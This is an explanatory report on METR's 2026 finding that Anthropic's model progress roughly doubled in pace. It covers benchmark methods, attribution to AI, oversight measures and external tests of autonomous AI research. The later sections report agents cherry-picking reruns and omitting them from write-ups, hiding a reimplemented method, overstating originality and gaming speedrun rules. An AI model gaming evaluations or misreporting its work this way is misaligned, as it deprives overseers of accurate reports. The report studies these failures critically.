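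It does this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that uses the same theory:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

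Here *P* is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1, a model one unit better has a 73% chance.

Models don't all have to be run on the same tests. If one model has been run on tests A and B, and another on B and C, their results on B link A and C. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its mathematics index to make the numbers comparable with the ECI. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the October 2024 version at 134.3, with an uncertainty range of roughly 130 to 139. A single score can be off by several points, so measuring a trend requires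 many models.

Anthropic's version uses the same method with far more private data. Notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe a collection of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, which the company combined with Epoch's public dataset. The two datasets have few results in common, so a score of 150 on the AECI is not the same as 150 on the public index. This matters less when comparing rates, because doubling every AECI score would double both the old rate and the new one, leaving their ratio unchanged.

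Outsiders can't recalculate the scores because the tests are private. The tests are also getting too easy, which Bot Mutiny lists among METR's caveats. With *a* at 1, a model four units above a question's difficulty has a 98% chance of answering correctly, and a model five units above has a 99% chance. A one-unit gain in ability therefore raises the score by one percentage point, compared with 23 in the middle of the scale. This problem is worst for the newest models, whose scores determine the recent rate.

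To look for acceleration, an analyst plots each model's score against its date and fits two straight lines, one before a chosen date and one after it. If the lines meet at the break *T*, the score at time *t* is

*A*₀ + *m*₁ × *t* before *T*

*A*₀ + *m*₁ × *T* + *m*₂ × (*t* − *T*) after *T*

and the acceleration is *m*₂/*m*₁, the new slope divided by the old one.

The slopes depend heavily on *T*, which accounts for the wide range that Anthropic reported in April. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope was 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it. Moving the break to Opus 4.6, the next flagship model, hardly changed the earlier slope but raised the later one to 67.4. That steeper slope covered only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it mostly reflected how good one model was. By October METR had about a year of models after the break.

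Sudden jumps create a similar difficulty. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, a new and larger type of model adds 8 points at once, and progress then returns to 15 points a year. After one year the total gain is 23 points, and fitting two lines that must meet at the break gives an apparent acceleration by a factor of about 1.5. After two years the gain is 38 points, or 19 a year, and the factor falls to about 1.3. If the slope had really changed, it would have stayed at 23 points a year. Analysts therefore need scores from models released after the jump to distinguish a lasting change in pace from a one-time gain.

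Epoch has a more systematic way of choosing between such explanations. In April it tested eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, used it to predict the scores of later ones, then added another model and repeated the process. It judged the curves by how accurately they predicted scores over the next six months. On the ECI, the best was a pair of lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data showed that progress had sped up but not which curve it was following.

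### The estimate

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (dprkay, 2026), gives the recent rate as about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate must have been about 15.

Mowshowitz says that including Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in the system card for one of the company's Haiku models, to 1.9. He thinks the unreleased models also make it untenable to argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, with the same pace of progress before and after it. That argument was still possible with the public models alone.

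A jump may still explain part of the change. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the points fit quite well if Mythos brought a sudden gain and the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Progress still speeds up in this version, as METR found, but the lasting acceleration is smaller. dprkay also notes that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and thinks they are different versions of the same underlying models, which would mean the chart has fewer independent observations than points.

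The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred method. When METR varied its choices, the central estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An acceleration of 1.1 would be hard to notice, while at 2.9 Anthropic would be making nearly three years of progress in one. The low figure is less likely than 1.9, because METR had reasons for the method it preferred, but the estimate depends heavily on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently.

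Adding other companies' models to the calculation reduced the acceleration to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make its old pace look slower than it was and exaggerate the change. If the recent slope is 29 points a year, an acceleration of 1.4 implies an earlier slope of about 21 rather than 15. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic has. Their scores would then be a poorer guide to ability, and including them would hide a real change at Anthropic. METR did not settle which explanation is right, which leaves open whether Anthropic's speed-up was closer to 40% or 90%.

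A separate calculation gave almost the same answer as the main one. In August Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both numbers come from one company's data about its own models.

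METR then combined the index with its other evidence, including what it couldn't publish. It concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Brinsa writes that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement.

The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, those whose results a computer or language model can grade. News coverage did not always make this clear. A summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR didn't measure how quickly Anthropic develops systems in general, and it said that the connection between its figures and broader real-world ability was uncertain.

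This caution is justified because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so the abilities that companies can improve fastest are also the easiest to benchmark. In April, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggested that companies had not been training their models for such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of early data for that test, which may be too little to detect a change. If Anthropic's progress is similarly uneven, its models could be improving at double speed on tasks that can be graded quickly and much closer to the old speed on work that can't, such as choosing a research direction.

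### How much of it AI caused

Anthropic's models could have started to improve faster for reasons other than AI. The company might have bought chips faster, hired more researchers or discovered a particularly fruitful method. METR had data on training compute and headcount, and said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Frontier companies improve their models partly by increasing training compute every year, but steady growth of this kind was already contributing to the old trend. Compute can make the trend steeper only if it grows by a larger multiple each year than it used to. Suppose, for illustration, that compute had been quadrupling every year and had supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, with better methods supplying the other half. If methods kept improving at the old rate, compute would have to contribute 2.8 times as much as before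 to raise overall progress to 1.9 times its old pace. Each quadrupling adds the same number of points, so the company would need 2.8 quadruplings a year, or nearly 50 times as much compute every year. METR would almost certainly have noticed such a change in Anthropic's records.

With compute ruled out, better methods are the remaining explanation, but this doesn't establish who or what produced them. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025, so the guess doesn't apply to the whole year.

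As a rough illustration of the percentage, if the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the excess is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. Without AI's extra contribution, Anthropic would have been improving its models at nearly 1.2 times the old pace. If AI were responsible for only half of the excess, the figure would be 1.45. The split also depends on how the acceleration is divided, because advances can multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them. If AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, it would have made progress about 1.67 times as fast, and everything else would have made it about 1.14 times as fast. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is much larger than the difference between these two methods, so neither result should be taken as a measurement.

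In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in which AI's help plays almost no part. Anthropic may have got the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. The public ECI shows that frontier progress became about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI, which had begun to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on a large scale. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up then, but in late 2025 their rate of progress also roughly doubled all at once, and it was fairly steady before and after.

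This theory explains why the industry as a whole didn't speed up twice. If AI agents had doubled the pace on top of the gains from reasoning models, the frontier should now be advancing about four times as fast as it did before 2024. Instead, nostalgebraist sees two companies that each doubled their pace once, at different times. The theory would also help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies. METR's earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, contains most of the time after OpenAI's break, so an average over all companies would already have been rising quickly, which leaves less room for a later increase. METR itself listed an unusually slow earlier rate at Anthropic as one reason its estimate might be too high.

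METR's account partly accommodates this, since it allows for other causes in late 2025. But it also requires AI to have become the main cause during 2026. That is possible, because the models improved a great deal over the year and Anthropic's staff used them more. If the boost from reinforcement learning had faded while AI's contribution grew, though, the two changes would have had to cancel almost exactly to keep the line as straight as it looks. If the boost had not faded, AI's growing help should have bent the line upwards. The straight line therefore counts against METR's guess but doesn't refute it, because the public data are sparse and a year of noisy scores may be too short to show such a bend.

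Davidson takes a middle position, accepting that AI has multiplied the amount of research labour but attributing some of the faster progress to research getting easier. Reinforcement learning gave companies a new way to improve their models, and the same effort produced more progress there than it had in pretraining. He considers this effect small if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration. If AI contributed less, easier research must account for more of it.

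EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR had cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration. METR had to give a best guess because Anthropic has no second laboratory doing the same research without AI to serve as a controlled comparison. Monthly estimates of algorithmic progress would have been the next best evidence, since they could show whether Anthropic's methods improved in one burst as reinforcement learning scaled up, or kept improving faster as each new model became available to the researchers. METR saw such estimates, but Anthropic removed them from the published text.

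## What METR concluded about human and AI roles

METR concluded that Claude was not yet carrying out the most important parts of Anthropic's research by itself, although it guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani quote its report as describing AI as "not yet able to make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions". METR limited this statement to the "most important parts" of model training. In a summary of the findings, Globaia calls AI's role assisted rather than autonomous and attributes the speed-up mainly to AI helping researchers.

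The finding concerns what AI could do in October 2026, and it isn't a general assurance that people control the research.

### What the finding excludes and allows

METR's statement covers only contributions that are highly significant, fully autonomous and in one of the most important parts of training. AI could already be making contributions that meet two of these conditions but not all three.

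"Highly significant" excludes small improvements. If an agent found a way for Anthropic to train an equally good model with 2% less compute, that would be useful, but few people would call it highly significant. A change that halved the compute would qualify on almost any reading. But fifty separate 2% savings would together cut the compute by about 64% (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36), so AI could contribute a great deal without making any discovery that METR would count.

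Work is not "fully autonomous" if a person supplied something the result depended on, such as the idea, the measure of success or help partway through. A person can still start the agent, since somebody has to. But if a researcher notices that the agent's experiment is testing the wrong thing and redirects it, the work is not fully autonomous, even if the agent then works alone for weeks.

The phrase "most important parts" excludes work outside training and probably also routine work within it. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer in the API, the connection through which other software uses the model. The engineer overseeing the work told Anthropic that a person would have needed four years to do it. Claude contributed a lot with little human labour, but the fixes made a service more reliable without making the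 next model more capable. The most important parts of training are presumably the choices that determine how good that model will be, such as which research directions to follow, what to put in the pretraining data and which abilities to reward in reinforcement learning.

In one clear counterexample to METR's finding, Anthropic would ask an agent to improve pretraining. The agent would pick an idea that the staff had neglected, test it on small models, discover that the method fails on larger ones, and work out why. It would then deliver a version that halves the compute needed for the next model, without any researcher choosing the idea, correcting the experiments or repairing the result. If METR is right, AI could not yet do this in October.

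METR's sentence describes what AI can do, but not how much authority Anthropic has given it. These can differ, because a company could keep people in charge of decisions that AI would make well, or let AI make decisions that it makes badly.

METR calculated the pace of progress from benchmark scores, but it seems to have based this finding on documents and staff accounts rather than a test, since its sentence about autonomous contributions begins with "We understand that". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it couldn't freely give the newest models a real training problem and watch what they did. Still, the people who train Claude are well placed to know whether it has run an important part of the process without them, and METR could compare their accounts with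 a large amount of internal data.

### "Signs of life"

METR added that Anthropic's researchers had described significant "signs of life", which implied that AI might soon make such contributions. In machine learning, a sign of life is an early result showing that a method works at all, even if it is still too weak or unreliable to be useful. For example, if every earlier model had failed at a task, a new model that succeeded three times in a hundred would show signs of life.

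METR relayed the researchers' descriptions of signs they had observed, which are weaker evidence than METR's own measurements. Chan and Huamani give no example of a sign and don't say how many of the fifteen or so interviewees reported one. "Soon" has no date, so it could mean the next model or one a year later. Anthropic redacted details of forecasts, so readers can't check what the researchers expected or when they expected it.

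Readers have reasons to discount reports like these. Anthropic had already found in the spring that its employees overstated what Mythos Preview had discovered by itself. The company was also preparing to go public while METR was there, and investors might welcome news that its product could soon do its own research. But the same investigation found that AI could not yet make these contributions, so METR was evidently not hearing only exaggerated praise of the model. METR had also seen benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, and it still thought the signs worth reporting.

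Anthropic's June essay contains some public evidence on a related ability, choosing what to do next in an investigation. The company collected 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, went off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

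These percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person's choice could have been better. Even mediocre advice will often beat a choice selected because it went badly. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. A gain of 13 percentage points on 129 comparisons is probably too large to be chance, though not by a wide margin. But METR's finding is closer to being about decisions such as what a laboratory should work on for the next six months, which are much harder than choosing the next step when debugging a training run.

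### How much research Claude "leads"

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This does not necessarily contradict METR, because Claude counted as leading if it did most of a task, under supervision, from a prompt that somebody else had written. The word is easy to misunderstand because a person who leads a research project normally decides what it is about, so Campbell (2026) sensibly put it in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

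For example, a researcher might ask Claude why a new model performs worse on long documents. Claude forms several hypotheses, runs the experiments and writes up an explanation. By Anthropic's definition Claude has led this task, even though the researcher decided that long documents mattered and will decide what to do about the result. The task wouldn't count as fully autonomous in METR's sense, so the two findings are compatible. Claude may also have helped with much of the other 74%, since the figure leaves out tasks in which it did a substantial part of the work but not most of it.

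Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measures for the public to track: the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute.

The share of research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but this figure can rise much faster than the amount of work Claude does, because it counts only tasks where Claude did most of the work. Suppose Anthropic's research consisted of 100 equal tasks, and that in February Claude's contribution to them ranged evenly from none to half. Claude would have led none of them. If it then took on another 13 percentage points of every task, it would lead 26 of them, although its average contribution would have risen only from 25% to 38%. The real distribution may be quite different.

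Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which creates further problems. A Claude model may miss the same mistakes that another Claude model made, and so rate a task as mostly complete when a person later had to redo half of it. The rating model may also lack information. For example, if two researchers came up with the key idea over lunch and one typed it into a prompt, the written record could make Claude's role look larger than it was.

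Such errors could substantially change the result. If the rater credited Claude with one in ten of the tasks that people had led, and made no mistakes in the other direction, a true share of about 18% would appear as 26%. The February figure of 1% is somewhat reassuring, because a rater that often favoured Claude should have produced a higher figure, provided that Anthropic used the same method in both months. But Claude was probably doing much less of each task in February, so there would have been fewer borderline cases to get wrong.

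The obvious check would be to have people rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings. In the September post, Anthropic said its outside evaluators would monitor measures like this one, so those evaluators could also test whether the ratings are accurate.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated the trend and concluded, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. Todd says this agrees with other forecasting methods. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August gives similar dates, reaching about 68% in June 2027 and 93% in December.

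The choice of curve makes a large difference, however. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few holdouts remain. A logistic curve, which has this shape, passes through the same two points and reaches 53% in October 2026 and 92% in February 2027. Alternatively, Claude may have taken over the easiest quarter of the work first, in which case the share would rise more slowly from here. Six months of data is too little to tell which is right. Anthropic also expects its measurements to shift if companies agree to slow the development of frontier models.

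Even if the share reached 100%, people could still be choosing every task and supervising every result, because Anthropic's definition of leading allows this. Todd's forecast of near full automation therefore also depends on Claude learning to choose good tasks at about the same time as it learns to complete them. This might happen, and Anthropic has argued that research taste could be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as it did with explaining why a joke is funny. But the share covers tasks that people chose for Claude, so its rise is only indirect evidence that Claude will learn to choose good tasks itself.

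### Why the share of code is a poor guide

Claude's share of Anthropic's code is much higher than its share of the research. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the proportion was in the low single digits.

Claude writing 80% of the code doesn't necessarily mean that people are writing less. Total output per engineer is eight times the 2024 level, so the 20% that Claude didn't write could be up to 1.6 times what an engineer wrote then. Many engineers probably write far less than before, though, and one employee said in June that they hadn't written any code for about five months.

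Counting lines of code also treats all lines as equal. In a July note that METR (2026) published, Kwa allowed that some low-stakes code might be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Kwa wanted AI companies to find better measures than line counts and relate them to research.

The share of code that Claude writes also doesn't measure how much of the research it directs. An engineer who decides to test a new training method and has Claude write all 2,000 lines of the experiment is still directing it. Conversely, an agent could choose every experiment in a project while a person wrote all the code by hand, perhaps because the company didn't trust the agent to change an important system.

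The share of code that Claude writes will soon become an even less useful measure, because it can't go above 100%. Once Claude writes practically all the code, the figure will stay the same whether people choose every project or none. Anthropic expects that when Claude's code is as good as its staff's, they will stop writing code and only review it. An automated Claude reviewer already does some of that reviewing, checking proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. In Anthropic's test on past changes, the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

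### How research can speed up while people direct it

One of Anthropic's AI safety projects, published in April 2026, shows how little of a project people may need to do while still directing it. The question was whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The researchers defined a floor, which was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did when they trained it on correct answers. They then measured progress as

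(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that scored 70 would have recovered half of the gap.

Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude-powered agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel and tried again. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, which was a small part of the labour but determined what the agents were looking for.

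The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the kind Anthropic releases. An agent working towards a fixed score can do extremely well without solving the problem people care about, so someone still had to find out whether the method was useful.

A simplified project on model training shows how this division of labour can double the pace. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether presenting the training data in a different order would produce a better model. The project takes ten weeks without AI and five weeks with it:

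| Stage | Without AI | With agents | Who does the work when agents are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question and define success | 1 week | 1 week | Researcher |
| Write and debug the code | 4 weeks | 3 days | Agents, with the researcher checking |
| Wait for the training runs | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | Nobody |
| Analyse the results | 2 weeks | 2 days | Agents, with the researcher checking |
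| Decide whether to use the method | 1 week | 1 week | Researcher |

In both cases, the researcher chooses the question and makes the final decision, and spends just as long on them. But the project finishes in half the time, because agents do six weeks of coding and analysis in one working week. If every project changed this way, and the company could find enough chips to run twice as many experiments, it would get twice as many results each year, even though AI chose none of the research directions.

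The researcher's own labour falls by more than the project's length does, from eight weeks to at most three, and less if the agents need little checking. The uplift is therefore at least 2.7, even though the project is only twice as fast. Cotra makes the same distinction on a larger scale when she infers a tenfold uplift from a doubling of overall progress. She compares it to researchers living in a time warp, where they do ten days of work for every day that passes outside. In this picture the researchers are still doing the research, and AI makes them much faster.

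The example also shows the limit of this kind of acceleration. Even if agents could write the code and analyse the results instantly, the project would still take four weeks, which is 2.5 times as fast as before. Going faster would require shorter training runs, or AI that could help choose the question and judge the answer. The "signs of life" matter because if AI could do those parts well, the remaining human work would no longer limit the project's speed.

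In its June essay, Anthropic considers the objection that the human part of research determines progress, so speeding up everything else matters much less than it seems to. A laboratory that tests bad ideas twice as fast may learn little. Anthropic replies that major new ideas, like the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. The company argues that even if Claude never develops good taste, each researcher can direct far more work than before.

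Anthropic's reply is persuasive about the past year, since METR found that models had improved twice as fast while AI still couldn't make the most important contributions alone. It also fits METR's warning in May that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The objection would be stronger if small improvements to known methods became scarce, because researchers would then depend more on new ideas.

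### How to tell whether people are withdrawing

Anthropic's 26% figure measures how much work AI does, but other measures are better suited to tracking what people still do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, mostly at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 measures of automation and its effects. Five of them could help show whether human involvement in research is shrinking.

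| Measure | What would suggest that people are withdrawing | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | Less time spent choosing experiments and judging results | More time spent on management or hiring |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI recommendations settle decisions that people used to debate | AI only summarises the evidence |
| AI permission lists | Agents may do more without asking anyone | The company has better safeguards |
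| Researcher headcount | Fewer researchers for the same amount of research | A hiring freeze or a change of strategy |
| Capital share of spending | More of the budget goes on chips and less on staff | Larger training runs |

Researcher time is especially informative because a company can use it to tell when it has moved from faster research under human direction to research that people no longer direct. In the ten-week project above, the researcher worked for eight weeks and spent two of them, or 25%, choosing the question and making the final decision. With agents, those tasks still take two weeks, but the researcher works for only three, so the share rises to about 67%. If AI later began to choose the questions too, the time spent on direction would fall from two weeks per project towards zero.

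Recording how people spend their time takes some effort, so Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations build software for it. Records of high-stakes decisions and lists of AI permissions are among the easiest measures for a company to start with. It would help to know how often people reject AI recommendations in high-stakes decisions. If executives accepted every recommendation for a year, the AI might have been right each time, or the executives might have stopped thinking the recommendations through. To find out which, someone would have to review a sample of the decisions and the reasons for them.

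Headcount and spending are easier to count but harder to interpret. If a company spent $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on chips, its capital share would be 80%. Buying another $5 billion of chips would raise the share to 90%, even if every researcher kept doing the same work. Headcount can mislead in the other direction, because a growing company may hire more researchers while giving each less to decide. Headcount also doesn't show how the remaining authority is divided. If automation let a company manage with far fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up making decisions about dangerous abilities with few checks on them.

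Chan and colleagues recommend combining measures because no single one tracks automation perfectly. For example, it would be worrying if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while also finding more defects in AI's research. Since companies may not want to publish all of this information, they suggest that governments collect some of it confidentially and perhaps release industry-wide totals. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources, but these are poor evidence of who makes the decisions. More direct evidence, such as permission lists and accounts of how a company chose its research directions, is inside the companies.

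## Tests of whether AI can do research alone, July to November 2026

Outsiders can't see how Anthropic chooses its research directions, but they can give a public model a research problem and check what it produces. Between July and November 2026, a Princeton-led team, the research group Epoch AI, and METR each published such tests. Readers can check much more of this evidence than of METR's evidence from inside Anthropic, most of which the company redacted.

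### From a research question to a paper

In most tests of AI research, an agent tries to improve a score that a program calculates, such as the speed of a training run. These tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they leave out problems for which nobody has defined success. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where peer review is a noisy measure of quality. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

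*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) introduced a method called shadow evaluation. An agent is given the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the researchers who wrote the paper review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

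The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, as Kirgis and colleagues call it, studies the characters that a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The TabPFN paper concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, and its question was how to build a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the data a model usually handles. The authors wrote both questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches.

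Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 to spend on its own tokens, credits for chips, and web access. It had six days to write a paper, including a one-day extension. It could pass work to other agents and get AI reviews of its drafts.

The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. When four rented machines kept crashing in the TabPFN run, the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. People only patched a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline and asked for more readable drafts. Among the team's collaborators, nine of the 11 who answered a survey question on this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

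The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave the Personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, called its experiments and methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected to its central inference. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would.

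Both agents had settled on an approach too early. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but got some encouraging results from the first method and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and discarded all of them within 14 hours, on the basis of small tests. It spent its remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that the detector couldn't work. The test's design may have encouraged this, because the agent had to submit a paper and had no option to report failure.

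The agents also made poor use of criticism. They ran their own AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision and found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both finished with more than half of their token budget unused, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

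The agents' work had some value. Both reviewers thought the initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, and each found some minor results interesting. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their experiments to make a result look better, and the agents had abandoned attractive claims that the evidence went against.

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose. It found a more realistic dataset than the Claude agent had used, but it too made no original contribution.

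The study covers nearly a whole research project, from forming hypotheses to writing up the results, though people chose the question. It supports METR's finding of limited autonomy, because the agents could do the work that speeds up human-directed research but couldn't judge which experiments would answer the question. But neither paper was about making a frontier model more capable, so the study is only indirect evidence about the most important parts of model training.

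### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI chose a problem closer to the work of an AI company. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which an agent must invent a technique for post-training, the training that a model receives after pretraining. Researchers had recently published such a technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared the agents' gains with SDPO's.

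The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide what to try next. Unlike the agents in the Princeton study, they had a numerical target, so they didn't need to work out what would count as a good answer.

By a generous measure, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and a company could use the extra time to train for longer with another method. Epoch therefore compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains from outside the scope of the task, which reduced the figure to 15%. For example, if the existing method scored 50 points and SDPO scored 60, Sol's technique would score 51.5. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

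Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If a useless technique's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average by luck alone. The agents' transcripts show that both recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the results. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns.

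In the spring, Anthropic had caught Mythos Preview exploiting chance in much the same way. The Epoch agents also overstated the originality of their techniques and barely acknowledged the methods they had borrowed from. A laboratory that delegated such a project would need someone to check the experiments as well as read the report, which would reduce the labour saved.

Epoch also tested newer models, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so a higher score could mean either that a model is better at research or that it remembers the answer. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It didn't say so in its write-up, but it had searched the code it was given for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

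The newer models still got worse results than the original paper, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. This qualifies the Princeton team's favourable view of AI engineering, because an agent that can write code, manage chips and run hundreds of experiments may still be unable to make a known method work as well as its inventors did.

Agents do better when they can test an idea quickly. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes AI agents trying to beat the human record for training a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Fable cut the time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds with a new technique, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record. Fable also gamed the rules, so people had to regrade much of its work. An agent can test thousands of ideas when each test takes two seconds, but a post-training method takes much longer to evaluate.

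OpenAI has described a more impressive case, in which Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol, given a brief prompt, found suitable settings, chose the chips and ran the post-training script. This is useful work on a real product, but running a training script doesn't require inventing a better training method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

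Epoch's test is more direct evidence for METR's finding than the Princeton study is, because better post-training methods are one way to make a frontier model more capable. Sol and Fable 5 could attempt the whole process, but neither made a significant contribution.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published its own tests of public models on 20 November, fifteen days after its report on Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, and added tests of judgement.

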